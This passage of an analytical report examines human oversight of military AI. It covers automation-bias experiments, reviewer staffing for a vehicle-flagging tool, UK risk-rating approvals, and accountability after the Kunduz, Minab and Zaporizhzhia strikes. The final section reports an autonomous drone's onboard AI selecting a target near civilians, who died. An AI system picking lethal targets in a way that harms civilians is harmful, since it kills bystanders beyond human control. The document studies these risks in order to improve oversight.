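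Other experiments found larger losses in accuracy. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants made simulated decisions about using lethal force, and random advice from a robot reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. They were less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so bad advice was more likely to stop them from firing than to make them fire.

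Wrong AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they are unsure. In an experiment reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to wrong advice cut accuracy by about 18 percentage points, made people about 16 points less likely to withhold judgement, and made them more confident in their answers. An analyst who has the option to answer "uncertain" may therefore rarely use it.

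Experienced people are misled by wrong AI suggestions less often than inexperienced people, but they are still misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a test in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent and 19.8 per cent correctly. Language models can mislead doctors too. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians followed a model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong.

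The studies tested soldiers and doctors under different conditions, so they are weak evidence that soldiers resist bad advice better than doctors do. The West Point cadets gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and the Australian trainees had just heard that the labels were unreliable, whereas the radiologists had watched the system get ten cases right in a row.

### What helps people catch mistakes

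Having people judge before they see the AI's answer may be a simple way to reduce their reliance on wrong advice. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people became much worse at matching faces when the AI was wrong. It cites preliminary evidence that judging first helps when people then treat the AI as a second opinion. The vehicle tool reverses this order by showing the analyst only images it has already flagged. The unit could mix in unflagged images and hide the tool's verdict until the analyst has answered, though this would take extra time.

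Explanations help people with some tasks, but in others they only make people more confident. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in three steps. They answered 37.0 per cent correctly when working alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer. An explanation, either a paragraph from a language model or a heat map of the important parts of the picture, left accuracy almost unchanged at 48.8 per cent but made people more confident.

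However, explanations improved accuracy on written logic questions. Cohen and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups and gave them advice from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Those who read a language model's reasoning answered 72.5 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for those who saw only its answer and 55.5 per cent for those who read an expert's explanation. One likely reason is that readers can check a written argument against the question step by step. An analyst cannot check a heat map over a blurred lorry this way, so explanations may help a commander reading a report more than they help the analyst.

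Confidence scores have helped people less. In a separate test, Cohen and colleagues gave visual puzzles to another 100 people. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer got 60.5 per cent right, not significantly better than those who saw only the answer. On the logic questions, people who saw probabilities scored 47.0 per cent, slightly less than those who saw only the answer. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants were more confident in their own decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, while the type of explanation made no difference.

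People probably need to learn when a particular tool fails. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed 74 studies and found that explanations were associated with better team performance when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with worse performance when they did not. The studies being compared also differed in other ways, but the finding gives the unit a practical reason to find out what the flagged vehicles really were and tell the analyst.

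Training can also cover how often the tool is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared people told how often an AI was wrong, people told how often it was right and people told neither. It concludes that a warning makes people less likely to absorb the AI's bias. The Australian experiment suggests that people who expect errors may also ignore correct advice. A more useful warning would name the conditions in which the tool fails, such as snow or dusk, so that the analyst knows when to doubt the tool.

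None of these experiments tested a second human reviewer, although armed forces often add one. The benefit depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose the first analyst wrongly confirms eight of the 198 mistaken flags, or 4 per cent. If a second analyst is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes, an average of about one error will get past both of them in every three such batches of images. If both analysts mistake hay trailers for rocket launchers, all eight errors could get through. A second analyst may also feel pressure to agree if they can see that a colleague has confirmed the flag. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) studied this kind of pressure among people who received advice from several AIs at once.

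### Patriot, Vincennes and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate accident, an American F/A-18. Three airmen died. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to a chain of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated systems for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe made errors, and the crews defaulted to the automated settings as standard practice.

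When a crew member lets an automatic setting run, it is hard to tell whether they trust it too much or are just following the unit's usual practice. If they are following usual practice, a course on automation bias will change little unless the unit also changes its default.

Too little trust can be as deadly as too much. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

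There is dispute over how carefully Israeli officers checked the output of the Lavender system in Gaza. A passage from *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in the comments on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), summarises the press reports. Officers formally approved or rejected each target, but many reportedly came to trust the system so much that they spent as little as 20 seconds on each one. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 reported targets in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

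The claim about 20-second checks comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military, which calls Lavender a database, rejects the reported figures. Kahn and colleagues, citing later press coverage, think the reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept. Lavender's design and training data are not public, so outsiders cannot settle the matter.

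If commanders did set those levels, the operators' psychology is only part of the explanation. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, which is a failure by senior officers rather than the operator. Such procedures might also explain why Israeli personnel were sceptical of software in an experiment but, if the reports are right, quickly approved its output in war. A commenter on the blog post suggested another explanation, that participants behaved differently because they knew they were being studied.

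### From the laboratory to an operation

Experiments can show that a weakness exists, but their percentages do not predict how often an analyst will make a mistake on duty, partly because analysts get tired. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty American personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The personnel searched sonar images over 24 hours without sleep, mostly with software that circled possible targets. Their accuracy with the software held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. A commander therefore has less reason to rely on an analyst's confidence when the analyst is tired. The study does not show that the software prevented a drop in accuracy, because nobody searched without it late at night.

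Most experiments also contain far more wrong advice than a good tool would give. Half of the guidance in the face experiment was wrong, and so were 40 per cent of the AI's answers to the logic questions. When a system is nearly always right, people get out of the habit of checking it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. At the other extreme, Smith and colleagues describe a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a system because it often gives false alarms.

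The vehicle tool could produce both problems in the same team. About two in three flags the analyst sees are mistaken, so the analyst may start dismissing real vehicles. If only one in 13 of the analyst's reports is wrong, the commander may stop questioning them. The analyst needs practice in recognising correct flags, and the commander needs occasional reminders of what a bad report looks like.

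Higher stakes do not reliably make people more accurate. The Israeli participants became more reluctant to accept the software's recommendations when more civilians were at risk. But in the experiment on saying "I don't know", raising the stakes did not significantly reduce the harm done by wrong advice. Even people who badly want to be right may be unable to tell when the AI is wrong.

Unlike cadets taking a survey, commanders have careers at risk. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that this gives them a selfish reason to follow the machine. They may look negligent if they wrongly overrule it, but if they wrongly follow it, they can say they used the most advanced tool available. Organisations can weaken this incentive by asking commanders to give reasons when they accept a recommendation, as well as when they reject one.

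The studies also differ from real operations in timing. Ten seconds to identify an aircraft is fairly realistic for air defence, but staff in a targeting headquarters may have hours for one decision and then repeat similar decisions for months. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short for anyone to develop bad habits.

Experiments on whether people follow AI advice also don't measure the effect of what the software has already removed. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there was a choice. If an analyst never sees the five missed vehicles, these experiments would not measure that as following bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not detect errors of omission.

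### When a team does better than either alone

People and machines often make different mistakes, which is the best reason to combine them. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, an earlier study of classification tasks, found that a person paired with a machine could beat two people, even when the machine was less accurate than the person. A human-machine pair could also beat a group of machines that were each more accurate than the person. A statistical model combined the person's and the machine's answers, so nobody had to decide when to overrule the AI.

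*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, human-AI combinations performed worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task and to reduce it when the AI was better.

In a logic experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the AI answered six out of ten questions correctly. People who read its reasoning accepted 89.2 per cent of its correct answers and replaced 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers with correct ones. On average, they lost 0.65 of a point by rejecting correct answers and gained 1.9 points by fixing wrong ones, so they scored 7.25, compared with 6 for the AI alone. The experiment did not test how people would have scored on these questions without the AI.

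More generally, a team is more accurate than its AI alone if *r*(1 − *p*) is greater than (1 − *a*)*p*, where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *a* is the share of its correct answers that people accept, and *r* is the share of its wrong answers that they correct. At the rates from the logic experiment, this is true only if the AI is less than about 81 per cent accurate. With an AI that was 95 per cent accurate, the same rates would give a team accuracy of about 87 per cent. People would probably defer more to a better AI, so they would reject fewer of its correct answers but might also miss more of its mistakes.

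One way round this is to ask for human judgement only where the AI's confidence is low. Cohen and colleagues reanalysed answers to the visual puzzles, accepting the AI's answer if its top choice was well ahead of the next and using the person's answer otherwise. Accuracy rose from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent. They worked out this rule after the experiment, so it needs a fresh test. It also fails when an AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence, as the vehicle tool might if it mistook a school bus for an army lorry.

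An overall accuracy score counts all mistakes equally, which a commander cannot do. An analyst who wrongly rejects ten real tanks but catches one school bus that the AI mistook for a tank lowers the team's score, even though the unit may be able to look for the tanks again tomorrow. If a force keeps a human check mainly to prevent attacks on civilians, it should measure how many mistakes of that kind the check catches, and count the rejected tanks as a drawback of the check.

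## Deciding how much human attention a deployment needs

A person can notice that software has mistaken a school bus for a tank, but only if they have time to study the image. No armed force has enough trained people to study every output of every system. Armed forces therefore have to choose where their people's time will do the most good, and for some systems that is long before anyone switches them on.

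### Where attention changes the outcome

The value of a check is roughly the chance that the output is wrong, times the chance that a reviewer will notice and act in time, times the harm this would prevent. If any of these is close to zero, the reviewer's time is better spent elsewhere. A sailor who watches a ship's missile defences fire has almost no chance of stopping the first mistaken shot. If the same sailor spends an hour beforehand comparing the defended area with airline routes, an airliner may never come within the system's limits.

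*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, describes attention as a finite resource. People are poor at watching automated systems because their attention wanders and they lose track of what is going on. After the Patriot accidents of 2003, the commander in charge of the missile batteries described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

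People stay more alert when they are searching for something than when they are only monitoring, so it helps to give them an active task. The team also needs to be the right size, because errors go unnoticed with too few people and coordination suffers with too many. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for the number of people needed to run uncrewed vehicles safely, *N*h = *N*v + *N*p + 1, where *N*h is the number of people, *N*v the number of vehicles and *N*p the number of payloads, such as cameras or weapons. The extra person is a safety officer. Three drones with one camera each would need seven people. But the formula doesn't account for how difficult the task is. Seven people may be too many for drones that photograph an empty desert and too few for armed drones over a town.

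### Factors that raise or lower the need

Two outputs of the same system can have consequences that differ in severity and reversibility. For example, supply software needs closer human attention when it orders blood than when it orders oil filters.

The time available mostly affects when people can pay attention. They have to do their thinking earlier if a system must respond within seconds, but can wait for better information if it has hours.

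A setting is open if people cannot be sure who or what will be in it. Boulanin and colleagues consider how predictable the setting is, how well users can observe it, whether they can keep civilians out, and whether an enemy can interfere. The uncertainty grows if the weapon moves around or stays active for a long time. The need for attention can also vary within one mission. A weapon may need less supervision while it is flying towards its search area than when it is armed and looking for targets.

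The amount of human attention a deployment needs also depends on how well people know the system's errors. If a unit has measured a tool's error rate in current conditions, it can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers will face. With a new tool or in a new region, it should check more outputs and record the results until it has a reliable figure.

A plan for live supervision also has to cover loss of communications, since an enemy can jam the link. Boulanin and colleagues advise users to restrict the types of target and add a fail-safe in case this happens, such as an instruction to return or shut down.

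The opening questions for British project teams cover some of these factors. According to the guidance page *How can the MOD AI Principles help me assess and manage ethical risk?*, teams describe which human decisions the AI would replace or inform, where people would use it and how much time pressure they would face. Teams have to consider the answers together, because the same reaction speed is far more dangerous over a busy town than over empty water.

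### Limits on the system, the setting and the supervision

Boulanin and colleagues divide the measures for controlling an autonomous weapon into three types: limits on the system, limits on the setting, and human supervision. They drew on existing weapons and on a 2019 workshop in Stockholm. Experts there worked through realistic fictional cases on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of measures suited every case.

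Limits on the system restrict what it may attack, where, for how long and with how many munitions. Programmers can also add schools and hospitals to a no-strike list. These limits keep working when the communications link fails or the operator is tired. But a target profile can include only what sensors detect, such as heat, weight, speed or shape, and a vehicle can change from military to civilian use without any of these changing.

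Limits on the setting keep civilians and friendly forces away from the system. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft by radio, while an army can put up barriers and signs. These measures can fail badly. Fences and warning signs did not protect civilians well enough from landmines, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. An exclusion zone is useful only if the force can keep people out for as long as the weapon is active.

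Human supervision can be close or distant. A person may choose a target unaided, pick one from the system's list, approve one the system has selected, or only be able to veto an attack. Boulanin and colleagues warn that picking from a list or approving a selection may amount to rubber-stamping, in which case the systems could be autonomous weapons "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

They conclude that most situations need all three families. For weapons that target people, they expect close supervision always to be necessary, because a soldier may surrender or be wounded at any moment. For weapons that target equipment, limits on the system and the setting may sometimes be enough. The ICRC (2022) included all three in its recommendations to states.

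The study covers only autonomous weapons, but the same division also applies to software that gives advice. A unit can change the vehicle tool's threshold, use the tool only on certain roads, or give reviewers more time.

### 670 flags and five reviewers

Suppose a larger version of the vehicle tool screens 10,000 vehicles in a day, of which 200 are military. It finds 90 per cent of these, or 180, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 9,800, or 490. The reviewers receive 670 flags, and only 27 per cent are correct.

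Reviewing a flag carefully takes six minutes, so reviewing the whole batch would take 67 hours. The unit's five reviewers can each spend six hours on the task, which gives 30 hours in all, or 2.7 minutes per flag.

This example assumes that reviewers keep 95 per cent of the correct flags however fast they work, and so pass on 171 military vehicles. If careful review removes 80 per cent of the mistaken flags, 98 mistakes get through and 64 per cent of the vehicles passed on are military. If hurried review removes only 40 per cent, 294 mistakes get through and the share falls to 37 per cent. The commander receives three times as many mistakes, each confirmed by a person.

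The unit could add staff, raise the threshold or use the tool on fewer roads. It would need 12 reviewers to check all 670 flags carefully. With a stricter threshold, the tool might find 80 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flag 1.4 per cent of the others, which would produce 297 flags. Or the unit could screen only the 3,000 vehicles on roads near the front, where 160 of the 200 military vehicles are. At the original threshold, this would produce 286 flags. Five reviewers could carefully check either of these smaller batches.

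| Option | Reviewers | Flags | Minutes per flag | Military vehicles passed on | Mistakes passed on | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried review | 5 | 670 | 2.7 | 171 | 294 | 37% |
| More staff | 12 | 670 | 6.4 | 171 | 98 | 64% |
| Stricter threshold | 5 | 297 | 6.1 | 152 | 27 | 85% |
| Fewer roads | 5 | 286 | 6.3 | 137 | 28 | 83% |

Adding staff finds the most military vehicles, but the unit has to find seven more trained people, and 98 mistakes still reach the commander.

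The result for the stricter threshold is probably too optimistic. The lorries still flagged by mistake are likely to be those that look most like military vehicles, and people may find them harder to reject too. If careful reviewers removed only half of them, 69 mistakes would get through and 69 per cent of the vehicles passed on would be military, which is still much better than the result of hurried review.

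Using the tool on fewer roads gives almost the same figures as the stricter threshold. But the commander then knows which roads nobody has searched and can send another drone, whereas nobody knows which military vehicles the tool has missed under a stricter threshold. Drivers on the unsearched roads also face no risk from the tool's mistakes. The disadvantage is that the unit has to know roughly where the enemy is, and the enemy can move.

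The unit could also reduce the work by checking only the vehicles it could strike that day. Suppose these account for 250 of the original 670 flags. Five reviewers could check them carefully in 25 hours and label the other 420 "unchecked", with a rule that nobody may strike an unchecked vehicle. This focuses attention on the vehicles for which a mistake could kill someone, but it works only if commanders obey the rule when they are in a hurry.

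### Risk ratings and who approves them

Senior officials' attention is limited too. The UK Ministry of Defence rations it by giving each use of AI a rating for ethical risk, based on how likely harm is and how serious it would be. The rating determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent under secretary, or ministers by exception |
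| Major | Defence-wide oversight, for example by the committees for joint requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation concerned, such as the Army, which may delegate approval to its ordinary processes |

These are the five ratings in JSP 936. The guidance page with the opening questions lists only four, omitting "severe". A cheap project can still go to a senior committee or a minister if its ethical risk is high enough.

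According to the minutes of a UK Ministry of Defence ethics panel in September 2024, the risk toolkit has two stages. A team first assesses the benefits, risks and safeguards itself. If the risk is medium or higher, the team should then consult relevant experts, and the highest risks need approval at a more senior level, with help from ethics specialists. The team records the risks and safeguards in a log. Panel members discussed whether the whole team or one person should keep that log up to date.

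The UK Ministry of Defence wants people to manage risks at the lowest appropriate level, so that safeguards do not slow development too much. This is a sensible use of senior people's time, provided the risk ratings are right.

### When the safeguard is a person

The ministry bases the level of approval on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. A project team can therefore lower its risk rating by counting human review as a safeguard. If the review is nominal, the team gets less scrutiny without having reduced the risk.

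This could happen with the 670 flags. Suppose a project is rated "moderate" if fewer than 100 mistaken flags a day reach the commander, and "major" if more do. The ministry has published no such cut-off. The team reports that human review removes 80 per cent of mistaken flags, leaving 98, so the project is rated "moderate" and the Army approves it itself. But the unit has only five reviewers, and 294 mistakes get through. The team's figure would be right if review worked as intended. A Defence-wide committee might have asked how many reviewers the unit had, but it never saw the project because of the "moderate" rating.

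Human review is particularly easy to overrate because a team can list it on a form without changing the system or hiring anyone. It is also harder to test than a software limit.

The ministry has good reasons not to base the rating on the risk before safeguards. If it did, almost any weapon would get a high rating, and senior officials would have less time for each case. Teams would also gain little from adding good safeguards, because they would not lower the rating. JSP 936 also requires senior leaders to keep evidence for their risk decisions, with advice from qualified people, so a careful leader could discover that the review was rushed.

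Another possible protection is the directive's "special attention" category, which covers AI used in physical attacks or in novel or contentious ways. These cases go to the ministry's AI policy unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether this condition applies to every special-attention case. If it does, a weapon whose risk was rated too low could miss this check as well. The vehicle tool might not fall into the category anyway, because it only gives advice.

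A better rule would still use residual risk, but would count human review as reducing it only as far as tests with the planned staff and workload have shown. The team would also calculate the rating without human review. If review alone had lowered the level of approval required, officials at the higher level would examine the staffing and test results before accepting the lower rating. Senior officials would see more projects, but the additional ones would all depend heavily on human review.

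Australia does not publish a comparable table of ratings and approvals. The Australian Department of Defence requires controls in proportion to "likely and potential consequences, including unintended outcomes". The Accountable Officer must ensure that the way people control a system suits its purpose and limits. This wording makes it easier to ask what happens if the reviewers fail, but without fixed levels of approval, more depends on the officer to raise that question.

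### Attention before, during and after use

The supply planner, the screening tool and missile defence all need human attention, but at different times.

| System | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply planner | A logistics officer sets limits on stock and spending, and lists the items that need approval | The officer approves blood, ammunition and unusual orders; a clerk checks 100 other orders a week | Staff compare the forecasts with what units actually used |
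| Screening tool | The project owner sets the threshold, and the unit matches the expected flags to its reviewers | Reviewers spend six minutes on each flag that could lead to a strike, and the commander decides | The unit finds out what the vehicles were and tells the reviewers |
| Missile defence | Officers set the targets, area and times, and warn civilian traffic | The crew watch for changes in the traffic and switch the system off if they lose a clear picture | Specialists study every firing and near-firing |

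Most of the planner's mistakes do little harm, and people have days to reverse them. The clerk should therefore choose the 100 orders at random, to find out whether there is a wider problem. If 3 per cent of orders are faulty, there is about a 95 per cent chance that the sample includes at least one faulty order. If the network fails, units can go back to a standard delivery list until it returns.

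The screening tool contributes to decisions that nobody can reverse, but reviewers usually have time to check its output. It operates in an open setting, because farmers and soldiers use the same roads. Most of the human attention should therefore go to individual flags during use. If reviewers lose access to their other sources, they should hold back their reports.

For missile defence, most of the human attention has to come before use. While the system is running, the crew can help more by watching for an airliner that has left its route than by trying to judge each incoming missile. Real attacks are rare, so specialists can learn a lot afterwards from objects that nearly met the conditions for firing. If one of those objects was a civilian aircraft, that is a reason to change the limits before the next watch.

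### What should trigger a new assessment

British teams must assess ethical risk at the start of a project, after significant changes and during regular reviews. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?* gives examples of these changes, including moving an AI system from office work to operations, giving it new learning abilities, or using it where different laws apply. JSP 936 also requires people to halt a system safely if it is causing severe harm, significant harm is imminent or there is a catastrophic risk.

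Less dramatic changes can also make a human check inadequate. Suppose the unit has found its 12 reviewers, and 64 per cent of the vehicles they pass on are military. Then most of the enemy withdraws, leaving only 50 military vehicles among the 10,000. The tool's error rates and the reviewers' care stay the same, but the reviewers now pass on about 43 military vehicles and 100 non-military ones, so only 30 per cent are correct. Someone who monitored only the software's error rates would see no problem, and the reviewers might feel less busy, because the number of flags has dropped from 670 to about 540.

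The unit therefore needs triggers that cover people and the setting as well as the software. If it kept five reviewers and used the stricter threshold, it might reassess the arrangement when:

- the tool produces more than 300 flags in a day, or a reviewer is absent;
- reviewers catch fewer than 70 per cent of the mistaken flags that testers plant;
- the share of flags that reviewers confirm falls by a quarter;
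- the unit moves, the season changes or the enemy starts to disguise its vehicles;
- reviewers lose a second source of information;
- anyone reports a strike that the unit stopped only just in time.

Boardman and McNeish count rapid reassessment during an operation among the unsolved problems. It is easier if people have already agreed what to do. For example, they could agree that when the number of flags passes 300, reviewers will keep to six minutes per flag and leave the surplus unchecked until the next day. The shift leader could then start this without waiting for a new risk assessment.

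### Does speed leave less room for supervision?

The argument from speed is that an enemy who lets machines decide will act before a force that waits for people. The slower force will lose ships and soldiers, so it must accept less supervision as war gets faster.

For incoming missiles, the argument against supervising each shot is right. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that the force should compensate with stricter limits on the weapon and the setting in which it is used. The force then has to put more thought into those limits.

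Strict limits make a weapon less effective militarily. An enemy who learns that a weapon attacks only radar vehicles in one valley can move them to the next. An opponent without such limits may hit more targets. In the example with 10,000 vehicles, using the tool on fewer roads left 40 military vehicles unsearched. British project teams are therefore right to consider the harm that might result from not using AI.

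Looser limits also carry risks, including attacks on friendly forces. The British guidance page argues, in a passage on urgent requirements, that "Doing something stupid faster than your opponent is not a strategic advantage." This is too simple when the only alternative to a fast system that makes some mistakes is no defence at all, but forces often have other choices. Missile defence is also a poor model for most of what military AI does. If the nearest aircraft needs two hours to reach a lorry, a reviewer can spend six minutes on the flag without delaying the strike, and another analyst can keep checking while the aircraft is on its way.

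Better AI may allow some limits to be loosened. Boulanin and colleagues illustrated the weakness of computer vision with a photograph of Barack Obama playing a prank, which software at the time could not understand. Current models can explain such a picture. But they also argued that an autonomous weapon would remain unpredictable however capable it became, because its surroundings partly determine when and where it attacks. Even if a model recognises lorries almost perfectly, the commander still needs to know who else may be on the road. Testers should show that the improvement holds in the intended setting before anyone loosens the limits.

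The hardest case is a fast attack in a crowded town where the enemy is jamming communications. Nobody can supervise the weapon, and no boundary or target type will reliably exclude civilians. Tighter limits would mean keeping the autonomous mode off and using another weapon, or waiting until the target leaves the town.

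## Finding who answers after harm

Even a careful unit with a well-tested tool will sometimes attack the wrong vehicle. If the strike kills a farmer and his family asks why, someone must have kept a record of it. An investigator needs access to that record and must be independent of the people under investigation. The investigator also needs a standard for judging what those people did, and anyone who fell short of it must face possible consequences.

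The law requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify a target, but a unit's own rules are often easier to apply. If those rules require a second source before any strike on a lorry, the investigator only has to find out whether there was one. A breach might lead to a prison sentence, the loss of a command, a payment to the victim's family or a minister's explanation to Parliament. If none of these is possible, the investigation can establish what happened, but no one is held accountable.

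### What to write down

For the vehicle tool, a useful record would hold at least six things.

| Entry | What it would tell investigators about the lorry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the unit was using the summer model or the one retrained on winter pictures |
| Inputs | Which picture the tool analysed, when the drone took it and what other intelligence was available |
| Output shown | What the analyst and the commander saw, including any warnings |
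| Time spent | How long the analyst looked at the image and how many others were waiting |
| Approvals | Who confirmed the flag, who approved the strike and what each of them had read |
| Limits in force | The threshold, the approved conditions and the maximum age of a picture |

The log should cover whole shifts, not only the strikes. To work out how often the analyst and the tool each made mistakes, investigators also need the flags the analyst rejected and some of the images the tool discarded. Someone outside the unit should keep a copy, because the people who use the log may have reasons to alter it.

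No log can show why the commander believed the report. Investigators have to ask the commander soon, because people remember a decision differently once they know it killed civilians.

### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). Forty-two people died. AI played no part in the targeting. The main facts are established because US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published a redacted version of its investigation in April 2016.

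An American special forces commander approved the strike to support Afghan troops, who wanted to attack an intelligence building that the Taliban had seized. He could not see that building or the hospital. The coordinates led the aircrew to an open field, so they looked for a nearby building that matched the description and chose the hospital.

The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates again a few days earlier. But the crew had taken off 69 minutes early without the list, and equipment that could have sent it to them had failed. Shortly before firing, the crew gave headquarters the coordinates of the building they were about to attack. Staff there had the list but did not notice the match. MSF telephoned during the attack, but the gunship had stopped firing by the time commanders understood the mistake.

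Generals from outside the command in Afghanistan led the investigation and interviewed more than 65 witnesses. They found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Central Command said this was not a war crime because nobody knew the building was a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, faced administrative or disciplinary measures, such as reprimands and removal from command, but nobody was criminally charged. The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured.

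MSF considered the penalties too light given the deaths and wanted an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under Additional Protocol I. The commission needed the consent of the governments involved to investigate, and they did not give it. Even so, within seven months of the attack, the public learned who had made which mistakes.

### The Minab school, 2026

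Missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. It was recognisable as a school in satellite pictures. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that a wall built in 2016 separated the school from a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, that it had its own street entrance, and that its yard had a football pitch by August 2017. The death toll is less certain. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 dead.

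American officials have told reporters that their forces fired the missiles, but Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

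The fullest account of who decided comes from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, who spoke to the Los Angeles Times. They described many small decisions that added up. The military still classed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The site was entered into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and command software, along with other possible targets, and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had once needed hours to prepare such lists, but much of the work now took minutes.

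Some American analysts knew that the site had changed. One noticed as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the school. Such a review was not required, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

AI's role is disputed. The officials said some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blames the people who gathered and analysed the intelligence, and argues that a closer look at satellite pictures or an internet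 search could have prevented the strike.

Both accounts can be true. Some people left a wrong entry in the database, and others later assumed that software would catch it. If nobody was assigned to check how old the intelligence was, both the staff and the supplier could honestly believe that checking was someone else's job.

Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents. According to The Next Web, Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Investigators could determine this from a log of model versions and outputs if they had access to it.

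In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission concluded that American forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. The mission also said the forces had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, which the unnamed officials' account does not mention. The State Department said it gives the findings no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto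 a referral.

The Pentagon's investigation could settle much of this. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported that in March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead it, and promised to share the truth "when we have it". The article also mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that is right, investigators should establish whether anyone looked at the building between them. CNN reported in July that the military had delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials had considered the investigation all but complete for several months.

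On 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The Kunduz report took two months less. Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. The check may prevent a similar strike, but the families still do not know who should have checked the school.

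### The Zaporizhzhia drone, 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officers and forensic specialists told The New York Times that the drone's onboard AI had chosen its final target. Outlook India (2026) notes that Russia has not publicly confirmed this, so the claim is not established, although the physical evidence for it is strong.

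According to the investigators, people sent the drone towards the petrol station, and its software then picked an object to hit, probably a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a crash, after people had decided to attack a petrol station in a city. The software's choice of target may have made little difference to the victims.

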